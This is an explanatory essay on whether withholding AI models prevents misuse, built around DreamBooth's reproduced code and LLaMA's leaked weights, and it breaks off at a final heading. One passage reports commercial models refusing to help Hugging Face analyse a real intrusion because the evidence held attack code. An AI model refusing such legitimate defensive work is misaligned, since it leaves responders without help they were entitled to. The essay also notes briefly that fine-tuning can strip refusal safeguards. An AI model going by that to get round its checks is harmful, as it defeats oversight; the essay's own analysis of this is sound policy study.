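# Withheld and leaked AI models: how much misuse restrictive release prevents

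## What it means to restrict a model, and why restriction may not prevent misuse

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models do not always publish them. They may keep a model in-house, let people use it only through a website, or send copies to vetted applicants. A common reason is fear of misuse, such as fraud, fake images, malicious software or help with weapons. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development.

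Restricting a model may not achieve what the developer intended. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) argues that people should assess release options "with realism about their likely impacts" and not take the stated intent at face value. In one of its two examples, Google researchers withheld the code for DreamBooth, a way of teaching an image generator to draw a particular subject, but one person had reproduced it 11 days later. In the other, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved applicants, but a week later the weights had leaked to the public.

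Seger and colleagues object to policies that are only nominally restrictive, not to restriction in general. In the same paper, they accept that limits on access may be wise for riskier capabilities, such as AI tools for drug discovery, which few people need and which a malicious user could use to find new toxins. A nominal restriction keeps outside researchers who respect it from examining the model, while people who ignore it get the model anyway. But the two examples were chosen because the restrictions failed, so they show that a restriction can collapse within days, not how often that happens.

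### What a developer can hold back

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its developer's involvement. If anyone may download the weights, the model is called open-weight. The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, or further training on a small, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning can adapt a base model (a general model that others build on) to legal drafting or to a minority language. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

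Developers can withhold more than a model's weights. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorts the parts of an AI system into three overlapping groups. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to query or adapt them. The second helps outsiders assess risk, and includes the training data, its documentation and evaluation results. The third helps outsiders build a copy, and includes the technical paper, the training code and the settings of the training run. The groups overlap because the training data is also needed to rebuild exactly the same model, even for someone who has all the code.

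A developer can therefore publish the paper but withhold the code, or publish the code but withhold the weights. Either choice limits misuse only if the missing part is hard to replace, which it may not be. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes how Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online had a fully working chatbot, while the rest could not generate any replies. Shevlane argues that technical information has no "sweet spot" at which a person knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

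Solaiman's gradient arranges the options in six levels, with examples placed by how their developers first released them.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with time between them to study harm | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | The image generator Midjourney |
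| Cloud or API | Use from the outsider's own software, through a programming interface (API) | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

In practice, releases don't fit neatly on the ladder. Staging determines when people get access, while gating determines who gets it, by approving only some applicants. A developer can gate a website, an API or a download, but these barriers are very different. A gated website stays under the developer's control after the applicant logs in. With a gated download, the developer hands over a file and trusts the recipient, as Meta did with LLaMA. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloads because recipients can send the weights to others, though it still presents some obstacle.

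Some people who can obtain a model's weights can't use them, so the date the weights become public is only a rough guide to when a given person could do harm with them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access, and divides access into resources, technical usability and usefulness for the task. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally, even in compressed form, took at least eight specialised processors worth about $200,000. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, ran on a personal computer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that with the largest open-weight models, the misuse risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A closed model with a good chat window may be more useful to an unskilled criminal than a free download that needs expensive hardware.

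### What restriction is meant to achieve

The simplest aim of restricting a model is to keep it from people who would misuse it. When Meta announced LLaMA, it said it wanted "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" and promised to decide on access case by case. Developers also want to keep some control over the people they let in. Shevlane calls this structured access, in which people use the model through the developer's service while the weights stay private. The developer can then watch for abuse, close an account, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

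None of that remains once a developer publishes the weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no one can recall the copies already made. This seems to me the best argument for restricting a model when in doubt, since the developer can still publish it later.

The third aim is to give others time to prepare. Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, summarised the company's case as being that the software industry needed time to prepare for the model's skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic goes further in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, where it hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

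Time only helps if the defenders use it before the attackers catch up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a simple model. Suppose selected defenders get a model early and finish installing their protection at an average rate $\mu$ per year, adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate $\lambda$, and the developer releases the model to everyone after $\tau$ years. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the chance that the defenders finish first is

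$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

If defenders need two years on average ($\mu = 0.5$) and adversaries need three months ($\lambda = 4$), a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time. An endless one would do barely better, succeeding one time in nine. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why the length of an embargo is a poor guide to its value.

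Developers also have commercial motives for restricting models, which is another reason to judge restriction by its effects. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it protects anyone from attack, and Shevlane describes OpenAI's GPT-3 arrangement as partly commercially motivated.

### Four ways a restriction can fail

Outsiders may rebuild a withheld model or method from its published description, and how hard this is depends on what they already have. To reproduce a new fine-tuning method, they may need only a capable programmer, the paper and an open-weight base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A detailed paper therefore gives outsiders most of the value of a fine-tuning method but much less of the value of a leading model.

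The weights may also leak, and any one of the recipients approved to download them could be the source. If the developer keeps the only copies on its own servers, an outsider needs an insider's help or a successful break-in to get them. That is harder, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Another developer may also produce an equivalent model without any leak or copying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how quickly this happens in hacking, using 70 narrow security tasks and simulated company networks. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that these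 results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Rivals can sometimes catch up faster through distillation, which means training their own model on the restricted model's outputs.

Finally, people with permitted access may misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues cite malicious code that people produced with early public versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and they note that customers who may fine-tune a closed model through its API can override its safeguards. Thieves can also steal a legitimate customer's access key. In these cases the developer can still detect misuse and block the account, which it can't do once a model has leaked.

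Safeguards on permitted access can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The company's response team asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. Commey, who recounts the episode, cautions that it was not a controlled comparison and does not say how often such refusals occur.

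Any one of these routes can end a restriction, so it lasts only until the first succeeds. In Commey's model, their rates add up. If, for illustration, a leak would take a year on average, a reproduction a year, and a rival's equivalent six months, the expected wait for the first of these is three months, shorter than for any of them alone. Perfectly secure servers would rule out a leak but lengthen the expected wait only to four months.

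How long a restriction delays someone also depends on who they are. A state agency can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or distil a hosted model, while a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. Withholding a model may therefore delay defenders longer than spies. Commey cautions that this does not mean the developer should publish the model, because some opportunists would use a free download but would never look for a substitute. A restriction may stop almost all of them, even if it does nothing to stop a determined state.

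### Marginal risk

How much harm a restriction prevents depends on what people could do without the model. A hardware shop that stops selling crowbars to discourage burglary will achieve little if five other shops on the street sell them. It might prevent a good deal of burglary if it is the only shop for a hundred miles, at least until another opens. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its framework for assessing open models on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. A restriction's protective value is the amount of this added harm it prevents, which shrinks as substitutes appear.

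Comparing a restricted model with the available substitutes has two weaknesses. First, a substitute may match the restricted model at one task but not at the one that matters for a particular harm. A model that finds software flaws equally well may still be much worse at carrying out an attack unaided. Second, small increases in risk add up. Each developer could truthfully say that releasing one more model makes little difference, even if the releases together add a lot of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same problem for successive model releases, each acceptable when compared with the one before.

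To judge a restriction by its effects, we need to know how long it lasted, whom it kept out during that time, and what misuse people have documented. Misuse is the hardest of these to establish, because developers cannot see how people use a model on their own computers, and an attack that a restriction prevented leaves no record. A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence either that restriction prevents misuse or that it doesn't.

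## DreamBooth: a withheld image method reproduced in 11 days

DreamBooth is a method for teaching an image generator what a particular dog, backpack or person looks like, so that it can put that subject into new scenes. A written description is rarely enough. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) tried dozens of times to describe a yellow alarm clock with a large three on its face, but Google's generator Imagen still drew a different clock. After further training on a few photos of the clock, Imagen could draw it in a jungle.

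Google published DreamBooth without its code, and others reproduced the method in 11 days. Seger and colleagues present this as a safety restriction that failed. But Google may have left out the code for other reasons, and most of the misuse that followed depended on later work as well as on DreamBooth.

### How the method works

Imagen is a diffusion model. During training, its developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to recover each clean picture from the noisy copy and the caption. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the user's text.

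DreamBooth continues this training with three to five photos of one subject. Every photo gets the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare word that will come to mean this particular dog. The user can later ask for "a [V] dog wearing a chef outfit".

The word has to be rare because the model already associates common words with other things. If the word were "blue" and the subject grey, the model would generate some grey subjects, some blue ones and some mixtures. A random string like "xxy5syt00" has the same problem, since the software may split it into single letters, which also have existing associations. Ruiz and colleagues therefore picked short, seldom-used entries from the vocabulary of Imagen's text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers.

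The ordinary noun in the caption also lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, such as how they look from behind, even if every photo shows this particular dog from the front. When the researchers captioned photos of a pair of glasses as "a [V] dog", the model had trouble drawing the glasses.

Fine-tuning then adjusts every layer of the image model. Ruiz and colleagues found that this gave the best likeness, but with so few photos it had two side effects. The model copied incidental details. One dog, for example, usually appeared lying on the same sort of fabric as in its photos. The model also drew the photographed dog even when the request was only for "a dog".

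The remedy was to mix in pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model had generated itself. Ruiz and colleagues call the resulting formula a prior-preservation loss, and training makes its value as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c,\epsilon,\epsilon',t}\left[\,w_t\,\|\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\;c)-x\|_2^2\;+\;\lambda\,w_{t'}\,\|\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_{t'}x_{pr}+\sigma_{t'}\epsilon',\;c_{pr})-x_{pr}\|_2^2\,\right]$$

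The part before the plus sign trains the model on the subject. Here $x$ is one of the photos, $c$ is its caption in numerical form, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the photo and how much noise go into the mixture at noise level $t$. The model's estimate of the clean photo is $\hat{x}_\theta$, and the squared difference measures how far that estimate is from the real photo. The weight $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many such estimates.

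The part after the plus sign preserves the class. It repeats the calculation with $x_{pr}$, a picture that the original model generated from the plain caption "a dog", and $c_{pr}$, that caption in numerical form. A model that draws the same dog for every caption does badly on this part. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this part, and the researchers used 1.

Imagen first generates an image at 64 by 64 pixels, and two further models enlarge it. Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned the enlarging models as well, because without fine-tuning those models added details that the real subject did not have.

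DreamBooth takes little computing time. According to the first version of the paper, training took about 15 minutes on one of Google's own chips. In a later version, the researchers also ran the method on Stable Diffusion, a free image model from Stability AI. That took about 1,000 training steps, or five minutes on a single A100, a common data-centre processor.

In the later version, the researchers also measured likeness by using a separate vision model, DINO, to compare generated pictures with real photos of the same subject. Identical pictures would score 1, and different real photos of one subject scored 0.774 on average. DreamBooth scored 0.696 with Imagen and 0.668 with Stable Diffusion, so people without access to Imagen lost little likeness. The scores don't show how well the method copies a face, because the 30 test subjects were 21 objects and nine cats and dogs, according to Google's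 *DreamBooth Dataset*.

### How an outsider reproduced it

On 6 September 2022, a programmer with the username XavierXiao created a public code repository called *Dreambooth on Stable Diffusion*. Xiao explained that Imagen and its weights were unavailable, but that the new code would still let people fine-tune an image model with a few examples. Training took about 15 minutes on two expensive workstation graphics cards (A6000s). Xiao demonstrated the code by training the model on three photos of a large rubbish container, then generated images of the container on a beach and on the moon.

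The 11 days run from 26 August, when Ruiz announced the method in a post that the technology site Dataconomy reproduced, to the day Xiao created the repository. Counting from the date of the paper, 25 August, gives 12 days. The recipe still needed work at that point. Xiao had at first generated only eight pictures of the general class, and on 9 September advised users to try 100 or 200, which was closer to the original method. The repository has sample pictures but no likeness scores, so we don't know how good the first attempt was.

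The paper contained most of what Xiao needed, including the formula, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes over the photos and a method for choosing the rare word. Xiao did not have to follow it exactly. The published learning rate gave poor results on Stable Diffusion, so Xiao cut it to a tenth. Xiao also used "sks" as the rare word instead of searching a vocabulary for one.

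Xiao also needed a good model to fine-tune, and one had just become available. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to just over 1,000 researchers. The company then released it to everyone on 22 August, three days before the DreamBooth paper. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed that people could download the model and run it on their own computers, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's DALL-E.

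Most of the code existed too. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, had just described Textual Inversion, another way to teach an image generator a subject from three to five pictures. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a new "word", a list of numbers, that makes the model draw something close to the subject. This limits the likeness, because the model can only draw what some input could already make it draw. On Stable Diffusion, Textual Inversion scored 0.569 for likeness in the comparison by Ruiz and colleagues, well below DreamBooth's 0.668.

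The code for the two methods, however, has a lot in common. Both load a few photos, attach a placeholder word and run a training loop on a diffusion model. Gal had released the Textual Inversion code on 21 August under the username rinongal. Xiao made "minimum changes" to it, according to the repository, mainly so that training would adjust the model itself and use the class pictures. Xiao also left in some old code that no longer did anything, and put this down to laziness.

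| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 August | Gal releases the Textual Inversion code |
| 22 August | Stability AI opens Stable Diffusion to everyone |
| 25 August | Ruiz and colleagues publish the DreamBooth paper without code |
| 26 August | Ruiz announces DreamBooth |
| 29 August | Gal adds unfinished code for tuning Stable Diffusion itself |
| 6 September | Xiao creates the DreamBooth repository |

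The 11 days are therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to reproduce an AI method in general. A month earlier, Xiao would have had neither the code nor Stable Diffusion and would have had to use a weaker open model or wait.

### Why Google published no code

Seger and colleagues write that Google chose not to release code, citing a risk to society. They quote the DreamBooth paper, in which Ruiz and colleagues warn that "malicious parties might try to use such images to mislead viewers". But the paragraph containing that warning doesn't mention code. In it, Ruiz and colleagues call the problem common to image generation and image editing, and ask future researchers to keep studying it.

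Ruiz and colleagues use the same paragraph in the first and later versions of the paper, and do not explain in either why they released no code. On a later copy of the project page, which links to the paper and a dataset, they repeat the warning and again give no reason. Seger and colleagues cite no other source for Google's motive.

Google did give a reason for withholding Imagen, the model underlying DreamBooth. On Google Research's *Imagen* page, the developers wrote that the risk of misuse raised concerns about releasing the code and demos, and that they had decided to release neither. They were also concerned about social stereotypes in the model's pictures and about training data that included pornography and racist slurs.

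That earlier decision may simply have covered the DreamBooth code too. Code written to fine-tune Imagen would have been of little use without Imagen, and it might have revealed how Imagen worked. This is only an inference, and concern about misuse may also have played a part. Google later published a repository with the test photos and prompts but no training code, and archived it in May 2024. By then, withholding the code could hardly have kept the method from anyone, so we can't infer much about the original motive from its continued absence.

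This weakens DreamBooth as an example of a failed safety policy, because it is not clear that there was a policy specific to DreamBooth. It is still good evidence for Seger and colleagues' practical point, because leaving out the code, whatever Google's reason, kept the method from outsiders for less than two weeks.

### What people later did with such methods

Ruiz and colleagues illustrated their paper with pets, bags and teapots, but Xiao's instructions already covered people. In the 9 September update, Xiao noted that the class pictures could look very unrealistic for "man" or "woman" and suggested using photos from the internet instead.

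The best evidence of what followed comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025). They searched the model-sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face for what they call deepfake models, which are image models fine-tuned to generate identifiable people. For ethical reasons they did not generate any images, and relied instead on the models' names, descriptions, tags and download counts.

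Researchers collected every model on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one such model, and one had shared 975. The 100 most popular models accounted for just under a tenth of the downloads, so demand extended far beyond a few stars. At least one model depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

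Hawkins and colleagues took 15,349 models from the two sites, choosing those whose names showed that they were based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a newer open-weight image model. They left out models with few downloads and labelled the rest by hand. About 2,080 generated identifiable people, and 96% of these models depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people had consented.

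These numbers measure the supply of tools, not the harm done with them. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. Sexual use is especially hard to count because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders good reason to avoid explicit tags. Only 0.2% of the celebrity models on the site were tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy". The study also leaves out every model that people made at home or shared privately. Hawkins and colleagues think the true total is much larger, which seems likely.

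It would still be a mistake to put the 15 million downloads down to DreamBooth. Uploaders had tagged 80% of the Civitai celebrity models as LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that researchers had developed for language models in 2021. A layer of a neural network contains a large grid of weights, $W$. DreamBooth in its original form changes the whole grid. LoRA leaves it alone and learns a small correction, which it builds from two thin grids, $B$ and $A$:

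$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million weights. If $B$ has 1,000 rows and eight columns, and $A$ has eight rows and 1,000 columns, LoRA trains only 16,000 numbers. Training then needs much less memory, and the result is a small file that other people can add to their own copy of the base model. According to guides that Hawkins and colleagues found, a usable model of a person can be trained from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes, with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount available in a good home computer.

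The software company Morphic explains in its glossary that people can follow DreamBooth's training procedure and save the result as a LoRA file. Some of the celebrity models probably draw on DreamBooth's rare word and class pictures, but we can't tell which ones from a "LoRA" tag.

The dates also suggest that DreamBooth was not the main cause. Of the roughly 2,080 models in the closer sample, 1,271 used Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, two years after Xiao's repository. In the full Civitai collection, uploads of celebrity models rose sharply in the month Flux came out and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024. The closer sample doesn't show how common LoRA was, because the only Civitai models the researchers included were LoRA models.

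### What hosting sites and lawmakers have done

When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Civitai banned "mature or suggestive" depictions of real people but not the models that could produce them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by advertising such a model with innocent sample pictures. Hugging Face's stricter rule banned content published without the consent of the people in it, but the researchers still found almost 200 deepfake models there.

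Civitai could enforce a rule when it tried. It banned photorealistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models made to produce them. The site also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all content depicting real people. That July, the news outlet 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. Civitai's ban therefore mainly made the models harder for casual users to find.

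Lawmakers have mostly restricted the images themselves. As of early 2025, according to Hawkins and colleagues, the United Kingdom banned sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them, and the United States had state laws but no federal ban on generating them. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave websites until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further and made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone to do so.

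These laws have an advantage over withholding code because they apply whichever method or model a person used. But someone who makes pictures on a home computer and shows them to nobody is very hard to catch.

### What a stricter policy would have changed

If Google had withheld the paper as well as the code, Xiao would have had no recipe to follow, and it might have taken longer for anyone to find a good way to stop the model from drawing the same dog every time. But the general idea was already public. Ruiz and colleagues cite an earlier method, MyStyle, which fine-tuned a face generator on about 100 photos of one person. On 29 August, a week before Xiao's repository appeared, Gal's Textual Inversion repository gained unfinished code for "pivotal tuning". In this method, the user first finds a word for the subject and then adjusts the model's weights around it, which is close to what DreamBooth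 does.

Withholding the paper might therefore have delayed good results by some weeks or months. Nobody can know exactly how long, because outsiders who might have found the same solution had no reason to look for it once it was public. Withholding it would also have delayed people who wanted the method for harmless purposes, such as making pictures of their own pets, and researchers studying how to detect or prevent its misuse.

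Keeping Stable Diffusion closed would probably have mattered more than withholding DreamBooth. Without the weights, people would have had to fine-tune an image model through its developer's service, if the developer allowed it at all. A developer can refuse to train on photos of strangers and can block sexual pictures. Hawkins and colleagues note that such filters often make these pictures harder to produce with closed models, while users can run an open-weight model without any filter.

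Even so, keeping Stable Diffusion closed would not have stopped the method from spreading. Gal and colleagues had built Textual Inversion on an older model, Latent Diffusion, which anyone could already download. Latent Diffusion made worse pictures, so fakes of real people would have been less convincing for a time. The researchers who had received Stable Diffusion before its public release could also have passed it on. Other companies could have released good open-weight models later, as Black Forest Labs did with Flux.

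Google did not control any of this. It had kept Imagen closed, but by the time the DreamBooth paper came out, another company had already publicly released a model that worked almost as well for the purpose. The jump in celebrity models after the release of Flux also suggests that the quality of the available base models affected misuse more than the secrecy of any one fine-tuning method. This is only a correlation, and Flux was also easier to fine-tune with LoRA, but by August 2024 public code for personalising image models had been available for two years.

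## LLaMA: restricted weights that leaked after a week

LLaMA is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Google had withheld its DreamBooth code, so outsiders had to rebuild it. Meta instead sent the LLaMA weights to approved applicants, any of whom could undo the restriction by sharing the files. Someone had apparently done so by 3 March.

### What Meta released, and to whom

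The models have about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights. They take in some text and predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then repeat this to write more. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

They achieved this by training small models on unusually large amounts of text, between 1 trillion and 1.4 trillion tokens. A larger model might have reached the same level with less training, but a small one costs less to run. The 13-billion-parameter model could run on a single graphics processor, which Touvron and colleagues hoped would let more people study language models. It also meant that people could use the model without a data centre if it leaked.

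Meta published the code for running LLaMA but restricted access to the weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that researchers' limited access to large models had held back work on bias, toxic comments and false information. Academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence.

### How the weights got out

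On Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly. Someone proposed adding it to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

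In an interview on 6 March, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher with the username shawwn, described downloading the leaked model. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so Presser looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and Presser was using LLaMA within about half an hour.

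Presser then shared the link publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser took another 90 minutes to put a copy on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. The announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and Presser assumed thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that although "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It also sent copyright complaints to sites that helped people get the weights. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a project that did this. GitHub applied the notice to the project and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total. This made LLaMA harder to find, but it did not affect the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded.

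Few of the people who downloaded LLaMA could have made anything like it. Touvron and colleagues estimated that training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 A100 processors. That is roughly a million processor-hours, or $2 million at the hourly rental price of $2 that Presser quoted. Presser, who had helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trains open models, recalled that the volunteers needed several months just to organise their training data. By comparison, Xiao's version of DreamBooth needed 15 minutes on two graphics cards.

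### Why one recipient was enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that thousands of people had access to LLaMA, so at least one was very likely to want to leak it. They added that many people in technology think it unjust for companies to hoard such models, and that others are simply annoyed that they can't play with them.

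The number of recipients matters a great deal here. If each of $n$ recipients has a chance $p$ of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose nearly all the recipients are trustworthy, and each has only a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights. The chance of a leak is then 2% with 20 recipients, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and Meta might have lowered the real one by choosing applicants more carefully. But it would have had to choose extremely well to make a leak unlikely with thousands of recipients. By July 2023, Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access, though that figure doesn't show how many it approved.

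Fear of being caught can also lower $p$. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with the links it had sent out. If Meta had warned recipients that it could trace their copies, some might have hesitated to leak them. But a careful leaker would have removed the link first, and catching the leaker would not have made the weights private again.

### How LLaMA came to run on home computers

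To generate text with the leaked weights at a reasonable speed, people needed a computer that could hold all of them in memory. A model with $N$ weights of $b$ bits each takes up $Nb/8$ bytes. Weights normally take 16 bits each, so the largest LLaMA model needs 130 gigabytes (GB), more than a single A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold.

Programmers can shrink a model by quantisation, which means storing its weights at lower precision. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so each weight has to be rounded. The software usually divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a step size $s$ for each block. It then stores each weight $w$ as a whole number of steps, $q$, and multiplies by the step size when it needs the weight again:

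$$q=\mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w}=s\,q.$$

If the step size is 0.1, for example, the software stores a weight of 0.234 as 2 and later reads it as 0.2. This makes nearly every weight slightly wrong, but the model adds up thousands of weighted numbers at a time and many of the errors cancel out, so its text is often only a little worse.

| LLaMA model | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
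| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |

Real files differ a little from these figures because the smallest model has 6.7 billion parameters and the software also has to store the step sizes. One 32-bit step size for every 32 weights would add one bit per weight. In *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, Willison reduced the smallest model's file from 13 GB to 3.9 GB.

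Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released the program that did this, llama.cpp, on 10 March, a week after the leak. According to the original notes, which Willison later quoted, Gerganov had put it together in an evening and did not know whether it worked correctly. It did work, and Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running the smallest model on a laptop the night it was released and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years for this.

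On 12 March, another programmer ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. It took about ten seconds per token, so a 100-token paragraph would have taken 17 minutes. The next day, someone ran it on a Pixel 6 phone, where the same paragraph would have taken 43 minutes. Both devices were too slow to run a spam business, but a good laptop was already fast enough for ordinary use.

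Quantisation was the smaller part of this change. GPT-3 would take up 350 GB at 16 bits, while the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes 6.5 GB at four bits, or about 54 times less. Quantisation accounts for a factor of four. The rest comes from Meta's decision to train a much smaller model for longer. (The comparison flatters LLaMA a little, because Touvron and colleagues ran their benchmarks on the original models and not on quantised ones.)

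Getting good text out of LLaMA was still awkward. For several days, many people on Twitter thought the model was bad. Presser traced the poor output to the settings in Meta's code, which made the text too random and let the model repeat itself endlessly. With better settings, LLaMA wrote a detailed autobiography of a Star Trek character. The smallest model Willison ran correctly named the first man on the moon, but when asked for pun names for a coffee shop run by otters, it offered "The Stag and Doe Café", which has nothing to do with otters.

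### Alpaca: a chatbot for under $600

LLaMA was a base model, so it had no training in answering questions. Presser pointed out that someone who wanted an explanation of relativity had to type the beginning of one and let the model continue. Presser expected someone to turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or two.

A week later, on 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described how a group at Stanford University had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. The group started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They gave some of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model in the GPT-3.5 series, and used it to generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100.

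This is distillation, since LLaMA learned from another model's outputs. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the answer from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 89 times. The comparison was small, and it does not show that the models were equally reliable. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. It once named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city has not been the capital since 1974.

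VentureBeat reported that Stanford had received LLaMA through Meta's approval process, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. Taori and colleagues published their data and training recipe but held back the Alpaca weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They also put a content filter and a hidden watermark on their public demo. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the team closed the demo on 21 March because of hosting costs and weaknesses in the filter.

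Anyone with the leaked weights could follow the same recipe without a filter. Taori and colleagues knew this, but argued that the recipe was so simple that publishing the data and code added little risk once they had described it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that careful researchers were obeying Meta's licence while bad actors could use the leaked copy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, similarly told CyberScoop that the model was now "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out" but still relatively closed to everyone else. This is Seger and colleagues' objection to nominal restriction, and it describes what happened with LLaMA quite well.

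### The misuse people predicted and the misuse they found

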